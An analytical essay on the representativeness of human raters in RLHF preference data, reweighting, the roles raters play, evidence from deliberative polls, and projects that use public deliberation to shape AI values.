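Early preference data came from few people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that Anthropic's HH-RLHF had 115 raters. They hired 3,603 for their own dataset, Community Alignment. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* also drew on a wide range of people. So did Ali, Zhao and colleagues in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, where they trained models on the ratings of separate social groups.

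| | PRISM | Community Alignment | Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 1,095, from the US and Germany |
| Balance | UK and US samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity | A subset of 2,215 balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | Recruitment aimed for balance on gender, politics, age, ethnicity and country |
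| Task | Score up to four replies to their own prompts | Pick the best of four replies | Score replies on five qualities, such as toxicity |
| Size | 8,011 conversations with 21 models | 233,319 comparisons | 27,375 ratings |

All three projects relied on people who sign up for paid online work. Matching such people to the census on three characteristics doesn't make them typical in other ways. PRISM's raters all spoke English, and the sample as a whole leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

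PRISM found that the choice of raters affects which chatbot ranks highest. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US raters than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among raters from Africa. Some of these differences may be chance, because rankings by random groups of 100 raters also varied a lot.

A second analysis measured how well the favourite model of a small group of US raters suited everyone else. Larger groups usually chose better. A group of 100 men chose worse for the population than a representative group of 100. A group of 100 white raters did at least as well as the representative group on average, but its choices left non-white people worse off. Even the most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of the people who saw it alongside three others, so no sampling method could have found a model that most people preferred.

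Ali and colleagues had people rate replies to prompts about gender. They report that men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, that conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and that Black raters rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white raters did. These figures come from regressions of a type that normally estimates odds, so the differences are smaller than they sound. If a woman has a 50% chance of rating a reply above some point on the toxicity scale, 18% lower odds would give a man a 45% chance.

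Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Chance-corrected agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, so a rater's group only weakly predicts how she will judge a particular reply.

Some of the differences between groups carried over into trained models. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on white raters' ratings scored 4.7 points better on the same measure than models trained on Black raters' ratings, and training on women's ratings instead of men's improved toxicity scores by 3.4 points. However, the scores came from an AI model, GPT-4o mini, so a model trained on conservatives' ratings could score lower and still suit conservatives better.

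The researchers also compared ways of handling disagreement among raters. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating. Part of this advantage may come from having more data, since each reply had about three ratings.

### Guidelines or personal views

PRISM's researchers gave their raters no definition of a good reply. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's researchers mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. This difference may help explain why OpenAI reported higher agreement than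 Anthropic.

Raters hired and trained like OpenAI's may choose the neutral one of two replies about abortion even if they would rather read the other. Such choices would not reflect public opinion even if the raters were more representative of the public.

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) describe RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, because it selects people, asks them questions and combines their answers to determine what a system may publish. They argue that current practice falls short of survey standards in how it defines the population, combines answers and interprets the results, and in construct validity (whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure). If raters are told to apply a developer's guidelines, their answers can't be reported as the public's views.

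From the perspective of content moderation, they criticize RLHF for building rules deep into a model, where outsiders can't easily examine them. They read OpenAI's technical reports and product documentation from 2017 onwards and concluded that companies disclose too little for anyone to judge whether a deployed chatbot reflects a variety of views. The survey criticism applies fully when a company presents its raters' choices as "human preferences" in general, but less to InstructGPT, whose researchers said openly that the raters stood in for them.

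### A principle or a reply

Surveys about AI often ask about principles, whereas raters judge particular replies. Before participants talked to any chatbot, PRISM asked them to rate the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity from 0 to 100. After each conversation, they rated how much the same qualities had influenced their choice of reply. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated.

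The correlation could be weak even if people keep to their principles when they see real replies. Average importance ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89, with little variation, and ratings that barely differ between people can't predict how their choices will differ. A rater who cares about facts also can't act on that if all four replies are accurate. The researchers suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak correlation.

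How a survey asks about principles also affects the answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what PRISM's participants wrote when asked to describe in their own words how an AI should behave. Only 49% asked for truthfulness, although the same people had rated factuality very highly on average. Most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. An open question captures what comes to mind first, and these answers averaged 40 words.

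People who asked for truthfulness also meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some wanted the chatbot to give unpopular views. A survey could find overwhelming support for truthfulness without showing which of two replies about a disputed vaccine study the public would prefer. Some participants also distinguished between what a chatbot should do by default and on request, which a pairwise comparison cannot record.

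Comparisons are also limited because people can choose only from the replies they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on her faith, and others a secular one. If the chatbot writes only secular replies, raters can't express a preference for one that draws on her faith.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers had the polling firm YouGov survey 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries as Community Alignment. For each prompt, respondents chose among a balanced reply, two replies expressing opposite values, and a standard reply from the AI model Llama. The researchers scored each person on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. They scored the replies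 of 21 chatbots the same way. In English, the chatbots' scores covered only 41% of the range of people's scores.

That figure probably overstates the mismatch. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the standard Llama reply, and those choices fit existing chatbots best. Random choices would also spread people's scores, because each person saw only about seven prompts for each of the two scales. If respondents chose at random among the three remaining replies, about a quarter of them would score below 0.3 or above 0.7 on a given scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

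The missing replies are a problem even if the 41% is too low. When chatbots wrote four separate replies to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked a chatbot to write all four replies together that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. The researchers used this method to write most of the opening replies for Community Alignment.

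Zhang and colleagues had both a large survey and a large group of raters. But the survey respondents and the raters judged replies produced in different ways, so their answers don't show whether raters choose as the public would. YouGov also usually surveys people who have volunteered for its panel rather than a probability sample.

### Reweighting raters' answers

If the gap comes only from who the raters are, a developer may be able to correct it by weighting their answers. Each rater's weight is

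weight = her group's share of the population / her group's share of the raters

Suppose young people make up 70% of the raters but 40% of the population.

| Group | Share of raters | Share of population | Choose A | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 70% | 40% | 70% | 0.57 |
| Older | 30% | 60% | 35% | 2 |

Among the raters, A wins with

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 35% = 59.5%

but in the population it loses with

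0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 35% = 49%

The 10.5-point difference is enough to reverse what the chatbot learns. Weighting changes the score gap between A and B from 0.38 to −0.04. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot is equally likely to write A or B at the start, training on the unweighted answers would make it write A about 47 times as often as B, while training on the weighted answers would make it write B about 1.5 times as often as A.

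A developer can multiply each answer's loss by the rater's weight or copy some of the answers. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested copying in a simulation. They invented two equally common types of rater, one more likely than the other to call a tweet offensive, and removed half the answers from the stricter type. A model trained on the answers that were left predicted probabilities further from the true share of people who would find each tweet offensive. Copying the stricter type's remaining answers corrected this. A standard measure of accuracy hardly changed in either case.

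Copying didn't help with hate speech overall, perhaps because raters seldom reported any, but it did help on the tweets that divided raters most. However, the simulation made every difference between raters depend on their type, and the researchers knew each rater's type. A real developer has to find out which characteristics affect people's answers, then collect accurate information about those characteristics from raters and the population.

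Weighting also makes the results less precise. In the example, 100 weighted raters provide about as much information as 70 raters drawn in the right proportions. If only 5 of the 100 were older, each would get a weight of 12, and the whole group would provide about as much information as 14 raters. If none were older, weighting could not make the results represent older people.

Weighting by age fails if older raters differ from other older people. Suppose 35% of older raters choose A, but only 20% of older people in general would. Support for A in the population is then 40%, but weighting still gives 49%. A developer can't detect this error from the raters' answers alone, so a probability sample would be valuable even if it covered only a few hundred pairs.

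Reweighting can't remove the effect of guidelines or reveal a preference for replies that no rater saw. It also gives extra influence to unstable answers from people in small groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found that some raters in PRISM gave very different scores to identical replies.

### Do raters need to represent the public?

Whether the gap matters depends on why a company asks raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects. The table applies these roles to the example in which raters favour A by 59.5% and the population would reject it.

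| Role | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | What the gap means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which reply best fits company policy? | Nothing, if the raters apply the policy correctly |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this reply true? | A problem only if the missing people know something the raters don't |
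| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | Would most people find this reply offensive? | An error in measurement, which weighting may correct |
| Authority | A random and representative sample | Should the system be able to write this? | The raters have no claim to decide for the public |

When raters are applying a company's policy or reporting a fact, disagreement suggests that some of them are wrong. But raters who represent the public should disagree wherever the public does, so removing those who differ from the majority makes the results worse. A developer who wants to know what the public thinks should also record how many raters preferred each answer, not just which answer won.

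Coyne argues that, for factual questions, a varied group of raters can be more useful than one that mirrors the population. People who use wheelchairs may notice a danger in travel advice that others miss, so they need to be among the raters even if they are few. Weighting their answers by their share of the population would reduce the influence of the people who know most about the problem.

Authority is the most demanding role for raters. Weighting counts each older rater's answers twice in the example, which may produce a good estimate of what older people want. It is less clear that weighting gives 30 people who signed up for online work the right to decide for everyone else their age. Coyne thinks raters can have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the company agrees to be bound by their decisions, which companies seldom do explicitly.

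One objection is that raters can't have authority over a company that hires them and writes their questions. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. But the law usually protects such agencies, whereas a company that dislikes its raters' decisions can retrain its chatbot the following month. The same doubt applies to "jury learning", a 2022 method that Coyne classes under authority. It makes visible which groups of raters determine a model's verdicts, and in what proportions, but the developer still decides both.

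Coyne mainly criticizes companies for mixing the roles. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. One rater may have applied OpenAI's policy, another her own view and a third what she thought most people believed. Collecting more answers of this kind would not show which standard each rater had used. A company that selects raters for agreeing with its staff and then describes their choices as the public's also shifts responsibility for its own decisions onto them.

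Coyne recommends splitting the judgments and choosing a role for each. For a reply about abortion, specialists could check the medical facts, trained raters could check that the reply follows company policy, and a representative sample could judge whether the chatbot should give an opinion at all. Coyne compares raters with authority to a small legislature, but legislators normally debate before they vote, whereas raters answer alone. PRISM notes that people might answer differently after discussing the question in a group.

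## What does deliberation do to people's preferences?

People who discuss a question first may answer it differently from people who answer alone. Most respondents to an ordinary survey have thought little about the question. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) add that people mostly talk about politics with others like themselves. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had more time, balanced information and contact with people who disagree.

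### How a deliberative poll works

The organisers give a questionnaire to a random sample of the population. They then send the participants briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members hold opposing views has already checked these materials. The participants usually meet for a long weekend, in small groups assigned at random. A trained moderator takes each group through the arguments without giving a view. The groups also agree on questions to put to panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, the participants fill in the same questionnaire again in private. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without taking part in the discussions.

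Participants never vote or try to reach a consensus. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that this frees participants from pressure to conform. The researchers treat the second questionnaire as an estimate of what the whole public would think after the same process. Nobody can check that estimate directly, because the whole public never goes through the process.

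The discussion seems to change people's opinions more than the reading does. In earlier polls that separated the two, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters met in Dallas for a weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them and a control group of 844 from a nationally representative panel. The participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the weekend. On 26 of them, the parties started far apart, with at least 15% of one party at one end of the scale and at least 15% of the other at the opposite end. The table shows average scores for six of the 26.

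| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people who came to the US illegally as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.24 → 6.15 | 7.16 → 8.56 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Set up a savings bond for every newborn | 2.68 → 1.35 | 6.82 → 3.51 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
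| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.26 → 2.57 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 7.0 → 6.47 | 3.9 → 3.21 | 3.07 → 3.26 |

Some of these changes are very large for one weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and the share of Democrats who supported the savings bonds fell from 62% to 21%. The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the change was significant compared with the control group. The control group's answers barely changed, so news events and answering twice can't explain the result.

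People who started at 0 or 10 also moved towards the other side on all 26 proposals. Some of that would happen without deliberation, since someone at the end of a scale can move in only one direction. But the changes were still significant compared with those of similar people in the control group. The gap between the parties narrowed significantly on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less.

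### Did the new opinions last?

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, asked the participants about the same 26 proposals ten months later. They combined each person's answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Subject | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
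| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All subjects | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the change had disappeared. About 30% of the change on immigration remained, and about 15% on foreign policy. Health care was the exception, but the change there had been small. The researchers say the long-term effects on policy opinions "appear to wash out" compared with the control group.

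On four of the five subjects, the participants' average ten months later was closer to their average before the weekend than to their average just after it. This counts against the idea that deliberation uncovers a stable preference that ordinary surveys miss. However, individual changes can cancel out in an average, so these results don't show whether individual participants became more or less consistent. To test that, researchers could give the questionnaire again a week or two after the event and compare how often participants and the control group repeated their own answers.

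The researchers reply that a deliberative poll consults the public while the arguments are fresh. They expect opinions to revert afterwards, as people forget what they heard and go back to their usual friends and news sources. This is a reasonable defence of using the results to advise a government, since the opinions people held after the weekend may have been better informed than the ones that lasted. But a government that acted on them would be following views that most participants no longer held the next summer.

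A year after the event, the researchers asked people how they planned to vote in the 2020 presidential election, but didn't repeat the policy questions. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The two groups remained similar in make-up, so dropout doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the weekend made participants more politically engaged, and found that participants followed the campaign more closely and knew more about politics. Biden's share was about 15 points higher among participants than in the control group. The researchers estimate that the change in policy opinions over the weekend raised the chance of voting for him by only about 2 points, so most of the difference remains unexplained.

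### Why a shared dimension prevents cycles

Deliberation could also make a group's preferences more coherent, even if people still disagree about what is best. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every individual ranking is transitive, as Ana, Ben and Cara's did. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black identified a condition that rules out such cycles.

Suppose the three raters are now ranking options for a local airport: end passenger flights (A), keep the current service (B) or expand it (C). The options form a line from least service to most. A ranking is single-peaked along that line if the person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction.

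| Rater | First ranking | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Ben | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Cara | C, A, B | C, B, A |
| Majority | A over B, B over C, C over A | B over C, C over A, B over A |

Cara wants more flights but at first thinks a half-used airport is worse than none. Her ranking has two peaks because she likes both ends of the line better than the middle. Rearranging the line can't give everyone a single peak, because that would require a middle option that nobody ranks last, and here each option is someone's last choice.

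If discussion persuades Cara that some flights are better than none, her ranking becomes C, B, A. All three rankings now have a single peak, and B beats each of the other options by 2 to 1.

Black's theorem covers any odd number of people with single-peaked rankings and no ties. When the people are lined up by their favourite options, the middle person's favourite beats every option to its left, because she and everyone whose favourite is at the same point or further right prefer it, and they are more than half the group. The same reasoning works for options to the right. Removing an option leaves every ranking single-peaked, so any three options also have a winner, which rules out a cycle.

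For this to work, people only have to agree on what the choice is about, in this case how much service the airport should offer. They can still disagree about the best option, and Ana, Ben and Cara still have three different favourites.

### How far deliberation moves people towards one dimension

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation produces this kind of agreement. They used nine deliberative polls in which participants ranked three to five options, on 13 issues in total. For each issue, they found the line that fitted the most people's rankings and calculated

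proximity to single-peakedness = people whose rankings fit the best line / everyone in the sample

This measure is 1 if everyone's ranking fits the line. With four options, even random rankings would score about a third, because 8 of the 24 possible rankings fit any given line. With three options, the minimum is two-thirds.

| Issues | Earlier public attention | Average share before | Average share after |
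|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policies in Texas (six polls) and sharing of tax revenue among towns around New Haven | Low | 49% | 63% |
| Goals for electricity supply in Texas (three polls) | Moderate | 31% | 42% |
| New Haven's airport, Australia's head of state and the British monarchy | High | 75% | 74% |

The share rose by an average of 10 percentage points across the 13 issues. The largest increase was on revenue sharing, from 52% to 80%. The options on that issue had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. On the three issues that the public had already discussed widely, deliberation made no difference on average.

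An experiment within the New Haven poll suggests that discussion caused the increase there. Half of the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed revenue sharing first. In both groups, most or all of the increase on revenue sharing came in the period when people were discussing it.

Agreement on the best option fell slightly on average and rose on only four of the 13 issues, so the increase did not come from people agreeing on a favourite. List and colleagues conclude that participants came to agree more about what was in dispute.

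The paper's tables suggest another explanation for part of the increase. In one of the Texas polls, only 149 of the 232 participants had a single favourite electricity policy before the event, and 224 had one afterwards. Under the paper's main definition, people without a favourite can't have a single-peaked ranking, so the share could rise just because more people formed a favourite. Dividing by the number of people with a favourite instead of the whole sample changes that poll's result from a rise of 15 points to a fall of about 5. Across all 13 issues, the average increase shrinks from 10 points to about 5. This correction is rough, because the paper doesn't explain why so many participants had no favourite. If they couldn't choose one, deliberation may have completed people's preferences as much as it arranged them along a shared dimension.

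The polls also can't show that deliberation removes cycles, because on all 13 issues one option beat or tied with every other option both before and after the discussions. Deliberation changed which option that was on eight issues. List and colleagues rely on simulations to argue that cycles are less likely when rankings are closer to a single peak. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy use their own simulations to argue that the usual view that deliberation protects against cycles needs qualifying.

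Agreement on one dimension can also exclude reasonable concerns. Cara's first ranking made sense if a half-used airport wastes public money. A discussion that got everyone to think only about the number of flights would remove the cycle by leaving out her concern about waste.

### Learning or following the group?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans, which he calls the law of group polarization. If most members favour a proposal, members hear more arguments for it than against it. They also compare themselves with the others and shift towards the prevailing view.

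Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll removes both causes. The briefing materials and expert panels cover both sides, members join groups at random, and nobody has to reveal a final opinion. They cite the narrowing gap between the parties as evidence.

However, the gap between the parties can narrow while the whole group moves further in the direction it already leaned. In the table above, the average of the two parties' scores for rejoining the trade agreement rose from 5.7 out of 10, already in favour, to 7.4. Both parties moved in that direction, and Republicans moved further. Sunstein's argument would predict the direction of that change, but not the result for the minimum wage, where the average fell from 5.8 (in favour) to 4.5 (against). A better test would check whether each small group moved further in the direction it had leaned at the start.

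Confident or high-status members could also dominate a group. Moderators try to prevent this. Over 90% of participants in America in One Room strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, but other participants may have influenced them without their noticing. *Deliberative Distortions?*, a study of small-group discussion, reports that domination, polarization and convergence of members' views all depend on how organisers design the deliberation.

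The briefing materials are harder to rule out as a source of influence. Reading alone changes few opinions, but moderators also use the materials to guide the discussion, so a missing argument may never come up. In America in One Room, opinions moved left on immigration and right on the economy, so a consistent political slant in the materials can't explain every change. The materials could still have been one-sided on particular proposals. Organisers could test this by having two committees write separate materials on the same proposals and giving each version to half the groups.

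There is good evidence that participants learn. In the polls that List and colleagues studied, the share of factual questions answered correctly rose by about 22 percentage points on average. Proximity to single-peakedness also rose more among people who knew more at the end, by 15 points compared with 5 for the rest. On the three widely discussed issues, it rose by 8 points among the better informed and fell by 11 among the others.

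This doesn't prove that learning caused the change. Better-informed participants may have been better at recognising which opinions politicians usually hold together, and may have copied them. List and colleagues doubt that copying explains the whole change, because participants learned so much and the shift was larger among those who knew more at the end. The more and less informed groups began only 3 points apart in their closeness to a single peak and ended 12 points apart, so their starting difference probably doesn't explain most of the final gap.

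People who answer questionnaires privately don't have to defend an unpopular answer, but they can still conform when nobody is watching. After the weekend in Dallas, Democrats' warmth towards Republicans rose by 13 points on a 100-point scale, and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats by 14. Someone who has spent three days with likeable opponents may move towards their views partly because she likes them. The later return to old opinions is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with people having learned something and then forgotten it.

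### Better estimates and better values

The clearest evidence that discussion improves answers comes from questions of fact. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked 5,180 people in an auditorium questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People first answered alone, then many of them agreed on answers in groups of five, and finally they could revise their own estimates.

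Averaging all the first answers reduced the error by 52% compared with individual estimates, because guesses that were too high and too low partly cancelled out. Averaging the groups' answers reduced the error further, and even four group answers, representing 20 people, gave a more accurate average than the thousands of separate guesses.

This result was not obvious in advance because, as Mercier and Claidière point out in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, averages work best when opinions are varied and independent, and discussion tends to make them less so. According to Delaware Public Media, the groups in the auditorium most often reported sharing arguments and reasoning together, rather than deferring to their most confident members. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, in a 2025 preprint cited in Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, attribute the benefit to groups breaking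 a problem into parts. For example, one person might know roughly how tall a ten-storey building is, and another might judge how many such buildings would match the tower.

Researchers can measure whether discussion brought people closer to the tower's actual height, but they have no similar measurement for how many refugees a country should admit. If one person says 0 and another says 10, and both say 5 after talking, they agree more, but nobody can show that their answers are more accurate. A group is usually right to ignore a member who thinks the tower is 2 kilometres high, but on a question of values, the member with the unusual answer may be the only one whom the policy would affect.

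Many political questions mix facts and values, so learning more about the facts can improve people's preferences. Some Democrats in Dallas worried about the cost of the savings bonds, and learning the cost could have given them a good reason to change their minds. But two people who agree on the cost can still disagree about whether the bonds are worth it. Researchers could separate the influence of facts from that of values by asking participants, before and after deliberation, what they think a policy would cost and do, then checking whether opinions changed mainly among those whose answers became more accurate.

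## Has deliberation improved the feedback used to train AI?

Deliberative polls usually ask about public policy. To use the method on a chatbot, a developer would have to get people to deliberate about its replies, then pass their decisions to a reward model. Konya, Turan and colleagues called this kind of work "remarkably nascent" in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). Several projects have since tried parts of it, mostly by collecting rules or values from the public. None set out to test whether deliberation makes a rater's choices steadier or removes cycles from them.

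### Reflecting with a chatbot

The simplest form of deliberation needs only one person. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a chatbot that questions a user about what she values and turns the conversation into her own reward model. Their first study used a simulated orchard in which four agents each own a quarter of the land. The user watches one agent pick apples and says whether it behaves respectfully, and why. The chatbot guesses which features she is judging by, such as whether the agent stays on its own land, and suggests others, such as whether it takes its neighbours' apples. She responds, and can go back and revise her judgments. The system then asks her about the cases where its predictions are least certain. A language model scores new behaviour by predicting her verdict from the whole conversation.

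The second study was about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In both studies, participants labelled 50 scenarios after the conversation, and the researchers tested the reward models on 20 of them. The orchard figures are averages of the accuracy on respectful cases and the accuracy on disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Orchard (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
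|---|---|---|
| Conversation with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Conversation without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network, 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| The same network, 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

Blair, Larson and Law's 2024 preprint, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, reports the same main result from the same 30 people, so it isn't separate evidence, but it explains the comparison more fully. Nobody used a chatbot without reflection. The researchers built the version without reflection from what each person had said before the chatbot made its suggestions. According to the published paper, both versions used the same number of examples, but the reflective one also had the user's replies to the suggestions.

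This leaves three possible reasons for the gain. The reflective model may have had more information. The suggestions may have changed people's minds, so the other version was using old views to predict labels that people gave after the conversation. (Seven of the 21 people in the orchard study went back to revise their judgments.) Or reflection may have helped people work out what they thought. Only the last would suggest that their answers had become steadier, and the researchers did not ask anyone to label the same scenarios again on another day.

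Several participants said in interviews that their idea of respect had broadened. Blair and colleagues see this as people refining their values, but a suggestion can also create a preference by drawing attention to something. If two halves of the participants received different suggestions and their definitions of respect then diverged, the chatbot would be shaping the values it was supposed to record.

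Reflection also takes time that users could spend on ordinary labeling. The conversation about car dilemmas took 18 minutes on average. At the speed people worked, 30 labels took about 7 minutes, and the network trained on them was 14 points more accurate. In the orchard, where people disagreed more about what counted as respectful, the conversation did better than 30 labels, though it took about twice as long. The chatbot ran on OpenAI models that are now several generations old, and a current model might learn more from the same conversation.

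### Projects that asked groups

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, came closest to having groups deliberate about chatbot replies. The Google DeepMind researchers recruited 44 Americans from four communities: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Specialists in online hate speech listed themes that mattered to each community, and the researchers used a language model to write conversations about those themes. They picked ambiguous conversations because clearly harmless or toxic ones would have given people little to discuss.

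Participants first rated six to nine conversations alone, on a seven-point scale of appropriateness, and gave reasons. Each then joined a 90-minute discussion with a professional moderator. The researchers turned the eight discussions into a set of rules for chatbots and compared it with three sets written by AI developers. The paper's stated contributions are the method, the rules and this comparison. The researchers don't claim to have trained a model or made ratings steadier. They could easily use this design to test steadiness, since participants had already rated the conversations once and could rate them twice more after the discussion.

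Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, worked with Meta on a much larger scale. In 2023 they held a "community forum", a deliberative poll on generative AI with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants did deliberate, but about general proposals, so the results could inform a company's rules but couldn't train a reward model directly.

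Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used public input to train a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe how about 1,000 Americans helped write a "constitution", a list of principles for a chatbot. A language model then used the principles to compare replies, and those comparisons replaced human labels in training. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the resulting model performed as well as or even better than Anthropic's usual version.

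The participants didn't discuss the issues with each other, but used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on other people's. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls this a kind of majority rule, but Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, say that the process favours statements with support across different groups of voters. Suppose one group makes up 70% of voters and another makes up the rest. If 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller group support a statement, it has 69% support overall. A statement that 65% of each group supports has 65% overall. A simple count of votes would rank the first statement higher, while the method that Klingefjord and colleagues describe would favour the second.

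Votes of this kind can't reveal a cycle, because each statement receives its own share of approval. They can also hide a conflict. Most people might approve of both "be honest" and "comfort people in distress" without settling what to tell the woman who asks whether her dog would have lived. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that many popular statements are too vague to guide a chatbot, such as "The AI should always do the right thing".

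OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person read between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four replies to each and explained the ranking. Ranking four replies gives six pairwise comparisons, so the study produced roughly 30,000 to 120,000 comparisons, enough to train a reward model. OpenAI instead used them to check its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. An AI model ranked the same replies by following the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

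OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of these disagreements and set others aside. OpenAI describes no discussion among participants. The deliberation took place inside the company, where reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy and risks that participants hadn't considered, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether they agreed with the final changes. It says that better methods would give people more context and more time to deliberate.

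### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues used a different approach, moral graph elicitation, and theirs is the only one of these projects that addresses cycles. They recruited 500 people who matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a chatbot might receive, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked the participant what they would pay attention to when answering it. If they replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made in their own life. It summarised their answers on a "values card", such as one about helping the girl make her own decision without pushing any agenda.

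GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and "only one small cycle".

That is weaker evidence of transitivity than it seems. The 85 values form 3,570 pairs, and the arrows cover less than 3% of them, which leaves little room for cycles. GPT-4 also wrote every story to look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so it helped determine the arrows' directions. Writing each story in both directions would show whether people were judging the values or the storytelling. There were also few answers per arrow. The 500 people judged three stories each, giving 1,500 answers, or at most 15 per arrow on average. If 45% of the public would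 accept a story, a majority of a 15-person panel would still accept it about 35% of the time.

The method depends on transitivity because it ranks the values with PageRank, the formula Google first used to rank web pages. If people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, C gets some credit for beating A, even though nobody compared the two. This helped "Informed Autonomy", the value that women with experience of the abortion question gave most often. It rose towards the top of the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. Its higher position under PageRank makes sense only if people would also choose C over A when asked. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this and that it needs more research.

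PageRank, like a reward model, ranks even values that nobody could rank. The researchers left out conflicts that they couldn't resolve, about 4% of cases, and ignored the arrows in the cycle. One of their proposals for training is to write a reply based on each value and use the ranking of the values to label replies as preferred or rejected. A reward model trained this way would get no information that some of the values had been in conflict.

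About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. But they never spoke to one another, and learned about these values from cards and stories.

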